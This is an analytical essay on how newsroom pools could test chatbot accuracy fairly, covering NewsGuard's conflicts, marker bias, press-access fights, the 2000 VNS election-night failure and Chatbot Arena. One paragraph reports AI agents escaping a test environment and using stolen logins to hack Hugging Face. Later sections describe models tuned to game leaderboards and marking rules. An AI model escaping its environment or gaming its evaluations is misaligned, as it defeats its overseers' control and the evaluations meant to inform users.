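NewsGuard has a reason to please the AI companies that license its catalogue of false claims, but an audit with poor results shows other companies why they might need the catalogue. Since June 2026 NewsGuard has also competed with AI companies through its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI. According to a press release (NewsGuard, 2026), the chatbot costs $6 a month and answers only from 12,000 websites that NewsGuard's journalists have rated as reliable. NewsGuard promised to split revenue equally with the publishers whose work the chatbot cites.

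NewsGuard uses its audits to advertise this product. In the press release, it contrasts NewsGuard AI with the leading models, which it says spread false claims on controversial topics 35% of the time. That figure matches the August 2025 round, when the rate was higher than in July 2025 or January 2026.

NewsGuard AI checks its answers against the catalogue NewsGuard picks its test questions from, so it would probably score unusually well in NewsGuard's monitor. Chatbots from companies that license the catalogue may have the same advantage.

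Publishers can also gain a financial interest in this chatbot. NewsGuard is recruiting "co-marketing partners", including public broadcasters, whose audiences get a third off the subscription. Some partners keep half of what these subscribers pay, or about $24 a year per subscriber. A broadcaster that brought in 10,000 subscribers on those terms would earn about $240,000 a year and would have a reason to want ChatGPT and Gemini to look unreliable.

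None of this shows that NewsGuard's analysts mark unfairly. Chatbots already did badly in its audits two years before it had a product to sell. When NPR marked chatbot answers about false stories from NewsGuard's files, about a quarter did not clearly debunk the story, not far from NewsGuard's own figure for January. But NewsGuard supplied the stories, so NPR's test checked the marking and not the choice of questions.

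### How a stake could change the result

Bias in the choice of questions is hard to spot because each question can look reasonable on its own. A publisher could choose breaking stories to make chatbots do badly, or settled facts to please a licensee.

Markers also have a lot of room for judgement. In the EBU study, 45% of answers had a significant issue and another 36% had only minor ones. Without inventing any faults, hostile markers could have raised the headline figure from 45% to 57% by counting a third of the minor issues as significant. Friendly markers could have lowered it to 30% by counting a third of the significant issues as minor.

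The usual safeguards each deal with part of the problem.

| Safeguard | Slanted questions | Bias for or against one chatbot | Bias for or against all chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the chatbots' names from markers | No help | Strong, unless the style gives the chatbot away | No help |
| Filing the plan before the test | Prevents later changes, but the plan may be slanted | Prevents a change of rules to suit one company | Prevents a change of rules after the results |
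| Markers from outside the news business | No help | Helps if they have no ties to the company | Helps |
| Publishing every answer and mark | Shows the questions asked, but not those left out | Lets others mark the answers again | Lets others mark the answers again |

A pool can make slanted questions less likely by drawing its questions at random from a long list. It should publish the list after the test, so that critics can see what it left out.

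To find out whether markers are too hard on chatbots in general, the pool could mix in answers written by journalists. They would answer some of the core questions in the style of a chatbot, with links. If markers failed 45% of the chatbots' answers and 40% of the journalists', the standard would be very strict. If they failed only 10% of the journalists' answers, the chatbots would look much worse than the journalists. Ten such answers in each of the 23 sets would have added 230 to the 2,709 that the broadcasters marked.

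The pool can also check its own marks for bias. If CBC's journalists marked ChatGPT harshly because of the lawsuit, the gap between ChatGPT and the other chatbots would be wider in CBC's marks than in everyone else's. Thirty answers per chatbot are too few to show this reliably, but a year of monthly rounds would produce 360 per chatbot.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its employees as well as its managers. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News/AP, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

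By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. According to ABC News, OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

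The researchers dispute this account. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

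The public evidence is not enough to settle the dispute. Korbak could have done the job as agreed and still passed on information that a policy protected. OpenAI could also have applied a vague policy more strictly to people whose views it disliked. To settle it, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

The dismissals may still affect future audits. Auditors who interview staff hope to hear about doubts that nobody wrote down, but employees will probably say less if they think talking to an evaluator could get them fired. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had already made employees more guarded, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

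A company and its auditor could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing which subjects employees may discuss with the auditor. The company would promise not to discipline anyone who kept to those subjects, and the auditor would know which questions to take to a manager instead. A pool of newsrooms that tests from outside doesn't need help from employees. If an employee sends a tip anyway, the newsrooms have long experience of protecting sources.

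### How companies have shut testers out

Outside testers can lose access too. In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook argued that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect privacy. An FTC official replied that the order allowed for good-faith research in the public interest, but by then the researchers had lost access to Facebook's ad archive.

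In a similar case, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that the company had banned Southen after the first results, and again after Southen opened a new account.

Even a lawsuit that fails can take a small tester a lot of time and money to fight. In 2023, Elon Musk's X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on X. X claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising and accused the group of breaking X's terms of service by collecting posts with a program. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

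A pool of 22 newsrooms would be harder to shut out than one artist or one laboratory. If a company closed one member's accounts, the others could keep asking the questions, and all of them could report what the company had done. But AI companies have more power over newsrooms than over academics, because they can stop buying licences or send fewer readers to news sites. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. A pool should therefore require its members to refuse any licence that limits their right to test the buyer's chatbot or publish the results.

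### AP, CNN and the White House

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The Associated Press (AP) kept the old name because its customers around the world know it, while acknowledging the new one. On 11 February White House officials told AP that its reporters could no longer enter the Oval Office, Air Force One and other limited spaces unless it switched to the new name, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025).

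Reporters cover these spaces through a press pool, a small group that shares what it sees with everyone else. The White House Correspondents' Association used to choose the members, but the White House took over the selection on 25 February, according to an order in the case from the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

AP had sued four days earlier. On 8 April Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that a government that admits some journalists cannot exclude others because of their viewpoints. But on 6 June two of three appeal judges suspended most of that ruling. They thought the president could probably choose whom to admit to small private spaces such as the Oval Office, though not to the East Room, a large hall for public events. The full appeal court left this order in place in July. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025), the Correspondents' Association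 and 46 news organisations supported AP in a brief for a hearing set for 24 November 2025. A year later the appeal still appeared undecided.

In September 2026 the White House withdrew the press passes of CNN, MS NOW and Politico. Judge Timothy Kelly temporarily restored their access on 24 September, and the administration then kept CNN and Politico out of the press pool on trips outside Washington (Schroeder, 2026, *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access*). Government lawyers argued that the three outlets threatened national security. Kelly rejected this argument, and in mid-October he blocked the ban while the case continues.

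Kelly found that the ban violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Court delivers second stinging blow to White House press ban*. The government has appealed. Klasfeld and Kirschner (2026), in *New court ruling in the White House press credentials case*, note that Kelly's order does not explicitly stop the government from excluding outlets from Air Force One and similar spaces.

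The courts have therefore protected news organisations' right to criticise the president better than their access to presidential events. A tester that lost access to a chatbot could similarly win a lawsuit and still have a gap of a year or more in its results.

Acting together to defend an excluded member carries a legal risk. The major television networks briefly suspended all their pool coverage of the president to protest CNN's exclusion. On 9 October the Justice Department announced that it was investigating them for possible antitrust violations, Schroeder reports. If a chatbot company or a government shut out one member of a testing pool, the others would be safer taking over that member's questions than stopping work together, and this would also keep the series going.

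### Official action against NewsGuard and other testers

Chatbot testers don't rely on government press access, such as a seat on Air Force One, so a government would have to pressure them in other ways. One way is through their customers, as in NewsGuard's case.

In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon afterwards became chair of the US broadcasting regulator, wrote to the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He accused the companies of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and asked about their dealings with NewsGuard. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard during an inquiry into advertising boycotts.

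That year the FTC also let the advertising group Omnicom buy a rival on condition that it did not take part in politically motivated boycotts. NewsGuard says that the FTC widened the wording after comments from Newsmax, a conservative channel that NewsGuard rates poorly, and that Omnicom can no longer use NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions.

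The FTC's concern is reasonable if competing advertisers secretly agree to withhold money from an outlet, but it is harder to apply to a single advertiser that buys ratings and makes its own choice. These steps don't forbid NewsGuard to publish, but they make it riskier to be its customer. A testing pool that gives its results away has no customers to pressure, but its funders could still be pressured.

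Many of the 22 broadcasters depend on public money, which makes them vulnerable to political pressure. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after Trump accused NPR and the television network PBS of bias.

The United States can also restrict testers' travel. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included the heads of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also tests chatbots, and the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites.

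Fact-checkers in other countries have faced worse pressure. In January 2018 the Philippine companies regulator revoked the licence of Rappler, a news site that later checked posts for Meta, because of money from a foreign investor. Rappler kept publishing while it fought the decision, and an appeal court overturned it in 2024.

An international pool can prepare for such cases by keeping copies of the chatbot answers it collects in at least two countries and, where possible, training a second newsroom in each language. The record could then survive if a government silenced one member.

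### Were the fact-checkers biased?

When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme in January 2025, he called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and claimed that they had destroyed more trust than they had created. In a statement the same day, the company said that some fact-checkers' bias showed in what they chose to check and how they checked it.

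Fact-checkers replied in an open letter organised by the IFCN. They called the charge of bias false and pointed out that Meta had required them to hold a certificate that obliges them to be non-partisan. They also rejected the accusation of censorship, because only Meta could remove posts or reduce their reach.

Republicans often get worse verdicts. Eric Ostermeier, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, counted the verdicts that PolitiFact gave from January 2010 to January 2011. It had checked about the same number of statements from each party, but gave its two worst ratings to 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones. The counts alone don't show whether Republicans said more false things that year, PolitiFact chose their weaker statements, or it marked them more harshly.

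Later researchers tried to separate them by replacing the fact-checkers with other judges. A 2024 *Nature* study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 Twitter accounts that had posted hashtags for Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended the pro-Trump accounts 4.4 times as often as the pro-Biden ones. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to unreliable sites, even when the ratings came from politically balanced groups of ordinary people or from Republicans alone.

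In 2025, Thomas Renault and colleagues found a similar pattern in X's Community Notes, the kind of system Meta chose to replace its fact-checkers. Users write the notes, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Of the posts that notes marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats.

This evidence makes it unlikely that slanted verdicts explain most of the difference. But it concerns posts and links on American social media, where many falsehoods are obvious. It is less informative about politicians' half-true statements, on which PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* often disagreed, and it does not rule out bias in the choice of claims to check.

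Fact-checkers also did not win everyone's trust, even when their verdicts were sound. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought that fact-checkers tended to favour one side.

### The questions most open to a charge of bias

A testing pool would almost certainly face the same charge. Its markers would mostly be journalists, and in a 2022 survey of American journalists 36% called themselves Democrats and 3% Republicans. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so people could easily blame a low score for Grok on the markers' politics. Money is involved too, because in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality".

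Questions with a documented answer carry the least risk. Anyone can check whether a link works, whether a minister said the quoted words, or when the polls close.

Some questions look just as simple but have disputed answers. If a user asks what the sea south of Louisiana is called, a marker who failed a chatbot for answering either "Gulf of Mexico" or "Gulf of America" would be taking a side in AP's dispute. The pool could accept both names or drop the question.

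Questions that ask for a description, such as the EBU's question about whether Trump was starting a trade war, are more open to accusations of bias. A supporter and an opponent of the tariffs could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether they amounted to a trade war. Judging whether an answer gave enough context raises a similar problem, because the marker has to decide which missing fact a reader needed. A list of false claims with eight that are popular on the right and two that are popular on the left would look partisan even if the pool marked every answer correctly.

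The pool could write some of its political questions in pairs. For example, it could ask a chatbot whether the government's main claim about unemployment is true, then ask the same about the opposition's. If the chatbot corrects one side's false claims much more often, readers can see the difference without relying on a marker's sense of balance. But parties do not make equal numbers of false claims, so the pool should not adjust the overall results to make them look equally truthful.

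For the remaining political questions, the pool could have two people with different politics mark each answer. Suppose both markers fail 250 of 1,000 answers, the left-leaning marker alone fails another 60, and the right-leaning marker alone fails another 40. The pool would report a failure rate of 25%, with a further 10% in dispute, and publish the disputed answers. It should still use the official record to settle documented facts, such as who won an election, so that one marker cannot make a false answer count as merely disputed.

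European newsrooms may find this difficult, because data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive and an employer can't simply ask its journalists how they vote. They could instead pay outside markers who agree to state their views. Using two such markers for every political answer would be expensive, so the pool might use them only for descriptions and context, and leave dates, quotations and links to its ordinary markers.

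## When everyone relies on one source and it fails

Even fair and well-funded testers make mistakes, and if every newsroom relies on the same test, they all publish the same mistake. This happened to American television networks on election night in November 2000, when five of them and AP got their figures from Voter News Service (VNS), a pool they owned together. Misled by those figures, the networks declared that Al Gore had won Florida, then retracted that and declared that George W. Bush had won the state and the presidency. They later retracted the second call too.

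### Why the networks shared one service

American counties count the votes, but the official totals can take weeks, so news organisations collect the county figures themselves on election night. In 1964 AP, its rival UPI and three networks began to share this work, according to testimony by Louis Boccardi, then AP's chief executive, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001). AP also kept its own reporters at the county offices, so the pool had a separate count as a backup.

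The networks also ran exit polls, in which voters fill in a questionnaire as they leave the polling place. Rising costs led the networks to start pooling these too in 1989, according to the Pew Research Center. In 1993 the vote count and the exit polls were combined in VNS.

Each network still decided for itself when to declare a winner, although CNN and CBS shared a team of analysts. But all the analysts worked from VNS's exit polls, vote totals and forecasts. Because the networks had the same figures, they competed mainly on speed. A panel that CNN appointed after the election called this a "collective drag race".

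### Two calls in Florida

At 7:50 p.m. VNS's model showed Gore leading by 5.4 points in Florida, with a chance of winning above 99.5%, according to the American Journalism Review. NBC had declared Gore the winner a minute earlier, and AP followed at 7:53. The team working for CBS and CNN had actual votes from only 12 of the 120 sample precincts. AP's editors had expected a much closer race and at first held back. They called it for Gore when early votes from sample precincts seemed to confirm the exit poll, although both sets of data had come through VNS.

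AP withdrew the call at 10 p.m. It might have done so sooner, but officials in Duval County had mistyped a figure and added 40,000 votes to Gore's total.

By 2 a.m. the errors favoured Bush. VNS's figures showed him leading by 50,000 votes with 180,000 left to count, but about 360,000 were left, and a faulty storage device in Volusia County had added 20,000 votes to his lead. Gore needed only 54% of the remaining votes to catch up, rather than the 64% implied by VNS's figures, and this was quite possible because many of those votes were in Democratic areas. The networks declared Bush the next president at about 2:15.

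AP did not name a winner, even though its count also contained the Volusia error. Its reporters and editors knew where the uncounted votes were and thought Gore still had a slim chance. Newspaper editors, many already past their deadlines, phoned to ask why AP hadn't named one. At 3:11, AP told its newspapers and broadcasters that the outcome was still uncertain, with Bush only about 6,000 votes ahead.

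The analysts for CNN and CBS could have checked AP's count or the state's website, but CNN's panel found that they had not. It was also hard for viewers to notice the problem. *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* concludes that the networks largely failed to mention their common source, so five identical calls looked like independent research.

### The reviews and the end of VNS

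VNS hired the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit, to find out what had gone wrong. The institute found no political bias and thought most of VNS's methods were sound. But VNS had estimated absentee votes badly, and its exit poll covered only 45 precincts in Florida, too few for an accurate result. Across the country, an average of 51% of the voters it approached took part, down from 60% in 1992.

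The 99.5% certainty shown on the analysts' screens was probably far too high, because it didn't account for some of these sources of error. The margins of error for chatbot tests have the same weakness, since they usually account for the choice of questions but not for a wrong reference answer or a lenient grader.

CNN's panel recommended repairing or replacing VNS and commissioning another service to run polls in parallel. VNS's new computer system broke down on election night in 2002, leaving the networks without exit polls. The owners closed VNS in January 2003, as The Washington Times (2003) reported.

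### What an independent test is worth

The networks saved money by collecting the figures once, but they gave up most of their chances to catch a mistake. Suppose a chatbot test misses 20% of faults. If two newsrooms share the test, both miss a given fault 20% of the time. If each runs its own test, and the tests miss faults independently, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Real tests are rarely fully independent. Suppose ten of every 100 faults concern information that both newsrooms take from the same source, so neither test can find them. Each test also misses ten of the other 90. Together they miss the ten shared faults and about one more (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 ≈ 1.1), or about 11% of all faults. The Volusia error was a shared fault, because VNS and AP separately collected their figures from the same county computer.

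Running two tests also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a fault in 5% of rounds, at least one will do so in almost 10%. A pool therefore has to investigate disagreements and not just publish the worse result.

### From one count to two and back

In May 2003 AP agreed to count votes for all five networks, according to the Southeast Missourian's *AP contracted to count votes on election night* (2003). AP had been the backup and was now the main source, with no VNS count to check it against. A new consortium of the same six organisations, the National Election Pool, took over the exit polls.

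AP and Fox left that pool in 2017. The next year AP launched its own survey, VoteCast, which invited a random sample of registered voters by postcard, according to the Daily Herald's *Understanding the vote* (2018). The other four networks kept the exit poll by the research firm Edison and switched from AP's vote count to Edison's. For several years American newsrooms therefore had two large vote counts and two surveys with different methods, so agreement between them was real evidence.

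In 2025, ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC went back to AP's vote count for the 2026 and 2028 elections, which meant that all the major broadcast networks would use the same supplier for the first time since 2016 (Axios, 2025). In November 2025, all five networks and AP also used the same poll, run by the research firm SSRS (2025), which had bought Edison. The table shows who supplied the networks in each period.

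| Period | Vote count | Survey of voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002 | VNS, with AP's count as a backup | VNS |
| 2004–2016 | AP | National Election Pool |
| 2018–2024 | AP for Fox; Edison for ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC | VoteCast for Fox; Edison's exit poll for the others |
| From 2025 | AP | SSRS |

AP's head of elections, David Scott, argues that news organisations should give voters "one source of accurate and trusted results" at a time of widespread misinformation, according to TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections* (2025). Two conflicting counts could feed suspicion of fraud. But although the networks' analysts still decide for themselves when to call a race, this protects viewers only against a hasty call, not against an error in the shared vote count.

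Some outlets still use a count other than AP's. Singh (2026) reports in *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls* that Decision Desk HQ supplies NewsNation, The Hill, Newsmax and X. Decision Desk HQ takes about 80% of votes from official election websites, while AP planned to send more than 4,000 reporters to county offices and polling places. Comparing the two counts would expose a reporter's typing error, but probably not a county's, because both counts would include it.

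AI companies now also use AP's vote count. OpenAI will receive it until the 2028 general election, according to the Associated Press' *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). If AP gets a close race wrong and ChatGPT repeats the error, a newsroom that checks the answer against AP will mark it as correct. A testing pool should check such answers against another count, and check them again when officials certify the result.

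### How agencies take back a mistake

A wire agency knows who its customers are, so it can send a correction to everyone who got the error. On 10 March 2024 AP, AFP, Reuters and Getty Images distributed a family photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, and news outlets around the world published it. That evening the agencies noticed signs of editing, including a sleeve that did not line up, and sent customers "kill" notices telling them to stop using the picture. Catherine apologised for the editing the next day. Having four agencies did not protect the outlets from the error, because all four got the picture from Kensington Palace.

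When a story contains an error, an agency usually sends a corrected version with a note explaining what was wrong. AP also asks outlets that used the wrong information to publish the correction. Singh reports that in 2018 AP withdrew its call in a California congressional race after the projected winner fell behind, and that it announced the withdrawal on the same account it used for its calls. But an agency cannot make a newspaper print a correction, and it may not know about websites that copied the story from a customer.

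### Chatbot Arena

AI developers also have a widely shared source, Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023. People type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Companies and journalists came to treat the resulting ranking as the standard comparison. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the rules favoured a few large companies.

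The Arena calculates scores from wins and losses. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)),

so a model with a lead of 17 points should win about 52% of the votes.

Some companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the gap was due to chance, but a company could publish the higher score and hide the lower one. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

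Large companies also saw more of the questions. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This shows that a model can learn the test without getting much better in general, though the experiment did not measure how much any company gained among human voters.

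Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models in the ranking. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in 2025 that the paper contained factual errors and that any company could submit more models for testing. It also said it published only the score of the model each company released. That rule removes the advantage of luck only if the score comes from votes cast after the company chose which model to release. LMArena refused to publish scores for unreleased models because outsiders could not check them. It was more open to changing how often each model appeared.

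Shortly before the paper came out, Meta had advertised its second-place ranking on LMArena, which it won with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version released for download later ranked 32nd. LMArena updated its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena has since become a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and later began selling evaluations to AI developers, so it now has a financial interest in pleasing some of the companies it ranks.

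### The same faults in a newsroom pool

Newsrooms that share one list of test questions would face similar problems. If the questions leaked, every newsroom's results would become too favourable at once, so comparing them would not reveal the leak. Rotating the questions limits how long a leak can distort the results.

Companies can also tune a chatbot to a known marking rule. If a missing link counts as a serious fault, a company could make its chatbot add links to every answer, whether or not they support the claims. Journalists who open the links would notice this, but it wouldn't be detected by a program that only counts them. A pool should also not let companies test several versions privately and choose which score the pool publishes.

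A blind spot in an automated grader may be the hardest failure to catch. Suppose an AI judge marks 3,000 answers and never flags a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Journalists then check a random sample of 300. If 1% of the answers have this fault, the sample would contain about three, which the journalists could easily mistake for ordinary disagreements. If one answer in 1,000 has it, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none.

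The planted faults suggested for certifying journalists would also work better here. A program can mark far more of them than a person can, so before every round the pool could give the judge 20 for each type on the EBU's list, or 760 in all. If the judge caught 19 of the 20 wrong dates but only two of the 20 misattributed quotations, the pool would know that journalists had to check quotations themselves.

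### Two test sets with separate staff

The safest arrangement would be to divide the newsrooms into two groups, each with its own questions, editor and AI judge. The judges should come from different companies, and the groups should use different reference sources where they can. Both groups would still need common definitions, because the many separate audits of 2026 were too different to be checked against one another.

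This need not double the cost, because two groups can ask 300 questions each instead of one group asking 600. The total amount of marking and the margin of error on the combined result stay the same, and the main extra cost is another editor and another set of checks. But comparing the groups' results would reveal only large problems. With failure rates of around 40%, their results for a chatbot would have to differ by about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

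When a gap that large appears, each group could mark a sample of the other's saved answers. If the marks agree, the questions probably caused the difference, perhaps because one group's list leaked. If they disagree, the marking is the more likely cause. Until the groups know the cause, they should publish both results and leave that chatbot out of the ranking. They may be pressed to name a winner anyway, as AP was at 3 a.m.

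### Corrections that follow the score

A small error in a shared test can change a ranking. Suppose one of 30 core questions has a wrong reference answer. Chatbot A answers correctly and loses a mark, while chatbot B makes the same mistake as the newsroom and gains one. A appears to have failed 12 questions and B 11. After the correction, A has failed 11 and B 12, so they swap places.

The pool should therefore give every published score a reference number linked to the exact questions, marking rules and chatbot version. It should also record who received the score, including members, regulators and the AI companies. If it finds an error, it can send all of them a notice with the old score, the new score and the reason for the change. Members would have to add the notice to any article that used the score, for example within two days. The pool would also have to check every earlier round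 that used the same question.

The notice would still not reach people who copied the figure from someone else. The EBU's 45% was still circulating nine months after publication, and a wrong figure could circulate for just as long. Members could print the reference number beside the score in every headline chart, so that anyone who finds an old copy can look up whether the score is still valid.
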